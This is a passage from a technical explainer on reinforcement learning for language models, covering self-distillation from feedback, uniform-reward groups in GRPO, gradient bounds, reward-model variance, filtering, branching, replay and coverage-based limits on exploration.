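Without a stronger teacher, a developer can let a model teach itself by showing it what went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model attempts a problem x and receives feedback f, such as an error message and the input that caused it. It then reads the problem and the feedback together and recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. The advantage is the change:

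Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

In a simple example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a much lower probability to the part of its code that sets the upper limit, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly change. The model doesn't have to write a corrected answer, so the extra computation is one more pass over the existing text.

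On recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many sampled responses. It can also work with only pass-or-fail feedback, by showing the model a successful attempt from the same group. On science questions and tool use, this method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

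Finer credit assignment explains only part of the gain. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one number per response, SDPO lost some of its lead but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helps even without token-level credit. Error messages and successful attempts also worked better together than separately. In a shorter run, accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

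SDPO relies on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes. It outperformed GRPO only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 model and by more with larger ones, but it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Mixing in some of GRPO's advantage estimate helped the weakest model. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it copied the student after every update, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training eventually broke down, compared with about 50% when the teacher lagged behind.

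The token scores can also be misleading. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a blog post, notes that some of the largest differences between teacher and student may reflect style, which is irrelevant to solving the task. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) warns that this kind of training can deteriorate in its later stages.

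Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a related method, *SRPO*, in which the model writes the criticism itself. It looks back at an attempt and its outcome and writes two to five short points about what to do differently. SRPO puts these points in front of the original prompt and uses the model's probabilities under the longer prompt as the teacher for fresh attempts from the original prompt alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 68.0% with GRPO and 70.0% with distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. By the researchers' count, SRPO used about a quarter of GRPO's computation.

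The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the lead over GRPO is between one and two problems. SRPO needs no larger teacher, but its starting model had already been trained on 400,000 prompts answered by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Among the unsuccessful reflections that Liu and colleagues analysed, 35% misidentified the cause of the failure and 42% gave only generic advice, such as to check the arithmetic.

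### Changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

GEPA uses written criticism to improve prompts instead of training the model. It keeps a population of prompts, has a language model revise them based on criticism of failed attempts, and retains those that score well. This works even for models available only through an API. The lessons stay in the prompt, so they apply only to requests that include it, and the model has to be good enough to follow them.

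Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, ran GEPA on Gemini 2.5 Flash as a baseline for their method. GEPA raised accuracy from 63% to 79% on a bracket-matching task and from 53% to 68% on puzzles about who is lying. Their method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write the prompts, reached 91% and 90%. The comparison was run by the developers of a competing method, on fewer than 50 test examples per task. On the lying puzzles, the trained prompt writer did not use the store of past criticism that it used elsewhere, so ordinary scores were enough to beat GEPA.

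### Does it work for human preferences?

Only the methods based on marked passages have direct support from human judgements, and the studies are small. There is some evidence that on-policy distillation can restore assistant behaviour. After Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the earlier version of the model raised the score to 83% without new human feedback. Similarly, distillation from a teacher trained with RLHF could transfer what the teacher learned from its raters, but it would add no new information about what people want.

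Self-distillation from criticism seems well suited to learning preferences, because users often say what they dislike about a response. But the evidence so far comes from code, science, mathematics and tasks with a clear success signal, and Liu and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. On a test of difficult user requests judged by a language model, Qwen3-8B's score fell slightly from 14.0 to 12.3 after training on programming with SDPO, and to 12.0 after training with GRPO.

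User criticism is also less reliable than an error message. A division-by-zero error shows that a program has failed, but a user who objects to an answer may be wrong. If the model tends to defer to users who disagree with it, its probabilities will shift towards the user's view whether or not the user is right, and self-distillation would train that shift into the weights.

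## When all sampled responses get the same score

GRPO learns only from differences between the scores in a group. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The group then adds nothing to the policy gradient, although the model spent just as many tokens writing it. The same thing happens when all eight responses are right. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group of 8 is uniform in this way is

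p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This comes to 92% at a success rate of 1%, 43% at 10% and 0.8% at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so the figure is also 92% at a success rate of 99%. All-correct groups do little harm because the model has little left to learn from those problems, but all-wrong groups do more harm, because they come from problems the model can't yet solve. If the objective includes a KL penalty, a uniform group pulls the policy back towards the starting model, because the penalty is the only term still contributing a gradient.

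Larger groups are more likely to include a correct response when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 32 responses will all fail 72% of the time, and a group of 256 will all fail 8% of the time. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of training problems before any reinforcement learning. A single response was correct 26.5% of the time on average (pass@1), and 81.3% of the problems had at least one correct response among 256 (pass@256). They conclude that most groups with uniform scores result from drawing too few samples, and that few of the problems are beyond the model's ability. But sampling 256 responses to every problem is too expensive for most developers, and a second obstacle remains even with unlimited samples.

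### A bound on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact policy gradient for a prompt is small whenever the policy's likely responses earn similar rewards:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · SD(r)^(2/3)

V(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x, with all rewards between −1 and 1. SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses, L is the length of a response in tokens, and γ measures how much the model's raw token scores change when its parameters change. The bound doesn't depend on the level of the reward, so a prompt on which every likely answer earns a mediocre 0.3 gives as little gradient as one on which every answer is perfect.

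The proof splits the responses into those whose reward lies within a distance c of the average and the rest. The responses near the average contribute at most 2Lγc, because shifting probability among them barely changes the reward. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have total probability at most SD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ · SD²/c². With c = SD^(2/3), the two parts add up to the bound.

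Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this because it enlarges the whole update. A prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts in the batch.

### How long a rare success takes to learn

A model with only two possible responses shows what a small gradient costs. Let the good response earn 1 and the bad one 0, and let a single parameter θ set the probability of the good response, p = σ(θ). The average reward is then p, and the two training methods have the gradients

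policy gradient: dp/dθ = p(1 − p)
SFT on the good response: d(log p)/dθ = 1 − p

When p is small, the first is close to p and the second is close to 1. If θ moves at a speed equal to its gradient, integrating 1/gradient from the starting point to p = ½ gives the learning time:

T(policy gradient) = (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 log[(1 − p)/p]
T(SFT) = 1 + log[(1 − p)/p] − p/(1 − p)

where p is now the initial probability. For small p, the first time grows like 1/p and the second like log(1/p).

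| Initial probability of the good response | Time with policy gradient | Time with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 10.2 |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

These times assume exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the gap. SFT has the advantage of being given the good response. Razin and colleagues prove the same relationship for a linear classifier, where policy gradient takes time at least on the order of 1/SD² and SFT takes at most on the order of log(1/SD). In the two-response example, SD² equals p(1 − p), which again gives roughly 1/p for small p.

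GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the slowdown when the success probability p is low. If the averages were exact, the division would change the gradient from p(1 − p) to √[p(1 − p)], and the learning time would grow like 1/√p. For an initial probability of 1 in 10,000, the learning time would be about 200 instead of 10,000. But at that probability, a real group of 16 responses contains a success only 0.16% of the time, so the average update is again proportional to p. The division therefore helps mainly when the model succeeds at least once in most groups.

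### Experiments on text generation

Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's responses all earned about the same low reward. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer a question about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead.

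PPO barely changed the reward on prompts whose sampled responses all got the same score. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the spread of a prompt's rewards before training and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by PPO reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all produced lower training rewards than PPO's default settings.

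Poor exploration could also explain these results, so the researchers ran a second set of experiments on classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs for which the model had learned the wrong labels, while SFT quickly learned the correct ones.

A little SFT was enough to get reinforcement learning started. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all the labelled inputs when SFT used only 1% of those inputs and 40% of the usual number of steps. This fits the theory, because rewards start to vary once SFT makes some responses answer the question, though SFT also prepares models in other ways. The models were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from a model of human preferences.

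### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but near-ties have a similar effect to exact ties. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3) as V shrinks, where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses.

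Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

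The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human ratings. They created a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. The policy still improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but these correlations are rough estimates because there were so few reward models.

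Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The algorithm in the main experiments subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the gaps between rewards but also magnify any noise in them.

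Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A developer therefore can't use a leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone to tell which one will work best.

### Dropping uniform groups

The simplest remedy for uniform groups is to discard them and keep sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DAPO* while training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four other changes to the algorithm raised this to 42%, and discarding uniform groups raised it to 50%. Because they added the changes one at a time, the last eight-point gain may depend on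 the earlier changes.

A group whose responses all get the same score contributes no gradient. Replacing it with a group whose scores differ makes each update less noisy, but the model has to write more responses per update. Although the extra responses use computation, Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, partly because training needed fewer updates and partly because a few very long responses determine how long each batch takes.

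This filter also discards most of the hard problems. With groups of 8 responses, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time passes the filter only 8% of the time. Xiong and colleagues instead draw more responses to the same problem. Their best version keeps sampling until it has enough correct and incorrect responses, or 32 in total, then trains on four, half correct and half incorrect where possible.

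The adaptive method made modest gains for the extra time it took. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 47.6% over four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored 45.3% with 4 responses per problem and 47.3% with 16, and DAPO scored 45.9%. The adaptive method needed only about 8 to 10 responses per problem, but each update took 2.8 times as long as GRPO's with 4 responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, updates took 1.6 times as long and the average rose from 53.3% to 54.6%.

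Sampling until the first success takes 1/p responses on average, which gives hard problems a weight of 1/p. Xiong and colleagues show that this weighting maximises the average of log p instead of the average of p. In the two-response example, it turns the policy gradient p(1 − p) into 1 − p, which is the gradient of SFT. The number of updates then grows only as log(1/p). But finding each success still takes about 1/p responses, so the computation shifts from updates to sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes increasing the advantage of rare correct responses that survive DAPO's filter, which also requires at least one sampled response to be correct.

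Late in training, most uniform groups are all correct, partly because the responses have become alike. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this similarity to the training updates, because reinforcing a response the model already considers likely concentrates the model's probability further, and correct responses tend to be the likely ones. Their method monitors entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls too low, the method trains only on responses with negative advantages, and when it rises too high, only on those with positive advantages. The model kept improving for up to four times as long, and its pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 50% higher than the baseline's.

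### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

A developer can also avoid uniform groups by choosing the problems beforehand. The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. In the two-response example the gradient equals this variance, so a problem the model solves half the time gives about 25 times as much gradient as one it solves 1% of the time. This resembles choosing informative pairs for human raters, but it saves sampled responses instead of judgements.

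Xiong and colleagues cite a rule that keeps problems for which 2 to 5 of 8 trial responses are correct. For their own experiments, they sampled 16 responses per problem from the base model, then removed problems with no correct responses or more than 6.

Such filters misjudge some hard problems. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of producing no correct response in 16 attempts, so the second rule throws out almost half of these problems as impossible. The estimates also go out of date as the model improves. A problem the model could never solve at the start may be ideal after 200 updates, but by then the filter has already removed it.

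On an unfamiliar task, there may be almost no problems of middling difficulty. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained models on logic puzzles and found that early in training, two batches in a row could contain no mixed groups. Their program then used the second batch anyway, which teaches the model practically nothing. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.5% to 42.6% on the puzzles, so a few lucky successes were enough for the model to start learning. The training puzzles came from an easier version of the set, which probably helped.

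### Branching partway through a response

The model can return to an intermediate point in a response and write several continuations from there, instead of starting every response from the beginning. Suppose it takes the right first step in one response out of 30 and then succeeds 30% of the time, so it solves the problem 1% of the time overall. Eight full responses have an 8% chance of including a correct answer, but a 24% chance of including the right first step. Eight continuations from that step would include both successes and failures 94% of the time. Branching could therefore triple the chance of learning something, if the algorithm branches in the right place.

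Branching also helps with credit assignment, because the continuations show how promising each step was, as they do in Math-Shepherd.

Earlier methods such as TreeRL and TreePO branch where the model is most uncertain about what to write next. Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, object that a model can be very uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same result. They divide the noise in the gradient estimate into uncertainty about which choice is better and luck in whatever follows it. New branches reduce the first, and repeated continuations of the same branch reduce the second. For a fixed budget, they prove that the best number of continuations n for a branch is

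n ∝ w · ‖∇log π‖ · σ/√c

where w is the branch's weight in training, ‖∇log π‖ measures how strongly its probability responds to the parameters, σ is the spread of outcomes after it, and c is the cost of one continuation. A branch whose outcomes vary twice as much should get twice as many continuations, and one whose continuations cost four times as much should get half as many.

Branching itself mattered more than where the branches were placed. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, Khomich and colleagues' method reached 38.2%, compared with 20.6% for ordinary GRPO. On a harder version of GSM8K, branching by uncertainty scored highest, at 82.8%. These were single runs, and the differences between branching rules were within the noise. Fixing a bug that had applied the advantages to the wrong tokens raised their method's score on the GSM8K problems from 54.7% to 78.1%. On the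 word game Wordle, which has clear turns to branch at, their method won 85% of games, compared with 79% for GRPO.

### Reusing old responses

A rare success is expensive to find, so a developer may want to store it and train on it again. The difficulty is that the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, while a stored response came from an earlier policy, π_old. An importance weight ρ corrects for the difference:

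E over π of [A(y) · ∇log π(y | x)] = E over π_old of [ρ(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y | x)], with ρ(y) = π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)

If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write a response, that response counts double. This correction is right on average, but the weight ρ varies widely for long responses because it is a product over all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, ρ is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. A few responses can then determine the whole update.

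If each token's log ratio varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 100 stored responses of 100 tokens each provide about as much useful data as 78 fresh ones. At 1,000 tokens each, they provide about as much as 8.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by using a separate ratio ρₜ for each token and clipping it. As Yu and colleagues write it, each token contributes

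min[ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

to the objective, with ε usually 0.2. This makes the update less noisy but slightly wrong, because the ratio for one token ignores whether the current policy would have written the text before it. The error grows as the responses get older.

Clipping also fails to limit some updates from failed responses. A is negative for these responses, so if a token has become much more probable since the response was sampled, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the update can be very large. For successful responses, clipping can be too restrictive. A token sampled at 1% probability gets no further reinforcement above 1.2% until the model samples again. Yu and colleagues raised the limit on this increase from 20% to 28% so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability.

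Another danger of leaving out the weights is that stored failures keep affecting training after the policy stops producing them, whereas with fresh sampling they would drop out. Each reuse of a failed response lowers its already tiny probability further by changing parameters that also affect other responses. The same problem may have limited what Tang and colleagues' policies learned from shuffled online data.

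Ordinary training already works with slightly outdated responses. Yu and colleagues made 16 updates from each set of sampled responses, so the last update used responses that were 15 updates old. Keeping a rare success for a few more updates goes only a little further, but training on responses from hundreds of updates ago is much riskier. Replay also can't help with a problem that the model has never solved.

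### Training on a single problem

If varied scores matter more than varied problems, a developer might need very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* with separate training runs that each used a single problem, including an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The best single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on 1,209 problems that included it gave the same score.

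The method reduces the number of training problems needed, but not the number of sampled responses. Each step used 128 copies of the sail problem and sampled 8 responses to each, for a total of 1,024. The model began to overfit the problem only after about 1,400 steps, when it had answered it about 1.4 million times.

The sail problem produced some groups with mixed scores from the start. Its official answer is 12.8, a slightly inaccurate rounding, and the untrained model gave that answer 6.3% of the time. At that rate, about 41% of groups of 8 contain a success. Nearly every problem Wang and colleagues tried brought a gain of 30 points or more, except those on which the model rarely earned any reward.

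Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet scores on other problems continued to rise for more than 1,000 steps. At 99% accuracy, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step still contain a failure, so some gradient remains. Wang and colleagues also added a loss term that encourages varied output, which probably helped some failures persist. The remaining failures explain how the model could keep improving, but not why the training worked so well.

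Much of the gain may have little to do with learning mathematics. Training without any reward, using only the term that encourages varied output, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues also found that for some problems, most of the improvement may come from the model learning to present its answer in the expected format. The same may be true of a large part of the gain from training on the full set.

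Wu and colleagues later found that the result depends on how good the model already is at the task. Training on very little data helped mainly on tasks where the model already had a high pass@k, such as mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B. On types of logic puzzle that it could rarely solve, the model learned little from training on one example, although ordinary training on many examples worked.

Researchers disagree about why Qwen models respond so strongly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points to contamination, meaning the models probably saw the test problems during pretraining. One piece of evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

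Wu and colleagues think existing skill matters more than contamination. Their best evidence comes from training with random rewards, which also works surprisingly well on Qwen models. On a set of puzzles that neither model appeared to have memorised, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards did better, reaching 82.4% for Qwen and 76.0% for Llama. Contamination therefore can't fully explain why random rewards work, but it may still be part of the reason that training on one problem worked so well on MATH500.

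## How the starting model's probabilities limit exploration

Filtering, branching and reusing old responses help only if the model sometimes succeeds. When good responses are very rare, the KL penalty limits how probable they can become, even if training works perfectly. The model also has to produce a good response before an algorithm can reinforce it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective that RLHF maximises is the sum over all possible responses of

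π(y | x) · { r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] }

The policy that maximises it has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange to get r = β log[π*/π_ref] + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

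β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy and any other falls short by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). DPO uses the same algebra to replace the reward with a ratio of probabilities, since the β log Z terms cancel when it compares two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a good response earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The formula multiplies the odds of the good response by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A good response with a starting probability of 0.001 rises to about 0.96. A starting probability of 0.0001 rises to about 0.69, and 0.000001 rises to only about 0.02.

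In the last case, where the response starts with a probability of one in a million, the best policy under this penalty hardly improves on the starting model. Its penalised objective is only about 0.002 higher, compared with 0.31 higher when the response starts at 0.001.

A developer can change this by choosing a smaller β. At β = 0.05, the best policy produces the one-in-a-million response 99.8% of the time. A larger gap in reward has the same effect, since only the gap divided by β matters. Developers who turn the penalty off, as many do with verifiable rewards, remove the limit, but they still have to find the response.

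### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how hard that search is. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the best policy's probability and the starting model's:

C_cov = max π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with β = 0.1, the coefficient is about 957 when the good response starts with probability 0.001, close to the 1,000 samples needed on average to find that response. For the one-in-a-million response at β = 0.05, the coefficient is about 998,000.

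If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the coefficient can't exceed exp(R_max/β), because Z is at least 1. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response has a coefficient of only about 21,600, even though finding it takes a million samples on average. The coefficient is smaller than the number of samples because even the best policy rarely uses that response.

When many responses are equally good, coverage depends on their total probability. A polite refusal can take millions of forms, each with a tiny probability, but coverage is still excellent if the starting model refuses politely 5% of the time.

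### Few scores but many samples

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts feedback and computation separately. Each score the algorithm obtains for a response counts as feedback, and each sample it draws from a model counts as computation. Some results let the algorithm sample from any policy it might train, while others let it sample only from the starting model. The algorithm receives a response's features, a list of d numbers that describe it, only when it samples that response.

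They study linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β)

where φ(x, y) is the list of features and θ the weights to learn. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy has exactly this form.

For these policies, the number of samples that any algorithm needs is at least on the order of

min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

unless it requests scores for a sizeable share of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text. Since C_cov never exceeds the second term, the bound is in effect the coverage coefficient.

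The proof uses one prompt and one hidden good response. The starting model nearly always writes a useless response, and the good response's features point in an unknown direction in d-dimensional space. An algorithm can sample from the starting model until the good response appears, which takes about C_cov attempts. It can also guess a direction and sample from the corresponding policy, but this makes the good response much more likely only if the guess is close enough. With 4,000 features and β = 0.1, a random guess has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of being close enough.

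The exact theorem is somewhat weaker than the short formula. For rewards up to 1, it has exp(1/(2β)) instead of exp(1/β), and it requires enough features to make guessing impractical. This exponential is only 148 at β = 0.1, where the theorem rules out very little, but about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. The result therefore matters most when a developer wants the model to move far from its starting behaviour.

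Ordinary online DPO requests a judgement on every pair it samples, so a million failed attempts also use up a million responses' worth of feedback. Xie and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with their two-response problem. They point out that it differs from the disadvantage of offline training because sampling from the latest policy doesn't fix it. If the latest policy also never writes the good response, its fresh samples are no more useful than old ones.

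XPO, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to DPO, needs a number of scores that grows roughly as d²/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. This bound doesn't include the coverage coefficient because each score provides information about the weights θ, which predict the reward of responses that nobody has scored.

In each round, XPO has to find the policy that minimises its loss, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently, even for linear softmax policies. The ordinary DPO loss is convex for these policies, so gradient descent leads to the minimum. XPO's exploration bonus makes the loss non-convex, so it may have many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

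### An algorithm that meets the bound

Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and whose computation grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. It samples a great deal but requests scores selectively:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the starting model.
2. It requests scores for the first pair whose features differ in a direction that earlier scored pairs left largely untested. Then it moves on to the next prompt.
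3. After enough prompts, it fits the reward weights to all the scored pairs.
4. It draws more responses from the starting model and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). In directions that are still untested, it ignores the estimate.
5. It requests scores for the response it keeps and for one ordinary response from the starting model, adds the pair to its data, and returns to step 3.

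Step 2 tests whether √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) exceeds a threshold, where v is the pair's difference in features and Σ is the sum of the outer products of the differences already scored. Every scored pair makes similar pairs less likely to pass. With d features there are a limited number of untested directions, so the number of scored pairs stays limited even if step 1 draws billions.

Ignoring untested directions in step 4 limits the computation. Otherwise, a wrong estimate could favour responses that the starting model almost never writes, and the algorithm might have to draw far more than C_cov samples to get one it could keep.

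| Algorithm | Scores needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Grows with C_cov | Grows with C_cov |
| XPO | Doesn't depend on C_cov | No efficient method known |
| SpannerSampling | Doesn't depend on C_cov | Grows with C_cov |

An algorithm can therefore learn from few scores without good coverage, but the computation is only feasible if coverage is good. Needing fewer scores matters most when feedback is expensive. A company that pays human experts to score responses can afford to generate thousands and discard most of them unread. If a program can check answers with very little computation, reducing the number of scores helps little, and generating the responses still takes computation. Some checking programs, such as those for long formal proofs, do take a lot of computation, though.

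SpannerSampling is far from practical. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

R_max² · d² / (β · min{ε, β})

scores, and the number of samples is about C_cov · R_max²/β² times the square of that. With 10 features, rewards up to 1, and β and ε both at 0.1, this comes to 10,000 scores. At a coverage coefficient of 957, it also comes to about 10 trillion samples. The proof establishes that the cost grows in proportion to coverage, but the other factors are enormous, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether they can be reduced.

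The finished policy is also slow to use because it selects among the starting model's responses, so each answer to a user can take about C_cov samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this extra sampling by changing the model's weights. The algorithm also requires the coverage coefficient, or an upper limit on it, as an input.

### Exploring one step at a time

Coverage looks much better over short stretches of text than over whole responses. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens, and the starting model gives each correct next token a probability of 50%. The starting model's chance of writing the whole response is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If β is small enough that the best policy nearly always writes this response, the coverage coefficient is also about 10³⁰. But at each token, the best policy's probability is only about twice the starting model's.

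Foster and colleagues prove that a second algorithm can take advantage of this by returning to partial responses and exploring from there. The branching methods tested on mathematics problems use the same idea. The algorithm's computation grows with the largest ratio at any single step, which is 2 in this example, instead of the ratio for the whole response. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

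The algorithm works backwards from the end of the response and estimates how promising each partial response is. This requires the best policy to have the linear softmax form at every step. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features doesn't imply this, and nothing guarantees it for real text. Still, the result suggests that a low success rate on complete responses can exaggerate how hard a task is, provided there is some way to recognise progress.

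### Best-of-N sampling as a measure of coverage

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst ratio, so one strange prompt can make it huge. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that looks at the whole range of ratios. For a target policy π and a model π̂, the coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

with y drawn from the target policy. It is the share of the target's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the target's probability, so lower values are better.

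N corresponds to the number of responses sampled in best-of-N, whose success rate with a pass/fail reward is pass@N. If the target policy gives some answer a probability of 1 and the model gives it 1/N, finding that answer takes about N samples from the model. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N can nearly match the target policy if the model's coverage profile is good, and only then.

Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises, can rank models differently. On a test where every prompt has one correct answer, model A might give that answer a probability of 10% on half the prompts, 0.1% on another 40%, and one in a million on the last 10%. Model B could be almost certain of the correct answer on 80% of the prompts but give it a probability of one in a billion on the rest.

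| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Success with 1 sample | 5% | 80% |
| Success with 100 samples | 54% | 80% |
| Success with 10,000 samples | 90% | 80% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 50% | 20% |
| Cov₁₀,₀₀₀ | 10% | 20% |

Model B has the better cross-entropy, and it is the right choice for one sample or a hundred. With 10,000 samples, Model A does better. The coverage profile shows this change because its value can vary with the number of samples, N, while cross-entropy is a single average.

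Model A would also learn more from GRPO, at least at first. With groups of 16 responses, about 81% of the groups on its easiest prompts contain both successes and failures. In nearly all of Model B's groups, the responses either all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO almost no training signal.

Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence from the correct distribution, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N.

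They suggest using this to choose the checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from. The true coverage profile is unknown because it depends on the true probabilities of the data, so their method compares checkpoints in pairs. For each checkpoint, it counts the held-out responses to which another checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability, and repeats this for every other checkpoint. It then picks the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way had higher pass@N than those chosen by KL divergence.

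### Why next-token prediction improves coverage

If cross-entropy is an unreliable guide to coverage, it may seem odd that pretraining on it produces such good starting models. A simple bound makes the problem look worse:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.05 per token comes to 50 over a 1,000-token response. Guaranteeing a Cov_N of 10% would then require N to be about e⁵⁰⁰. Real models reach 10% at a much smaller N.

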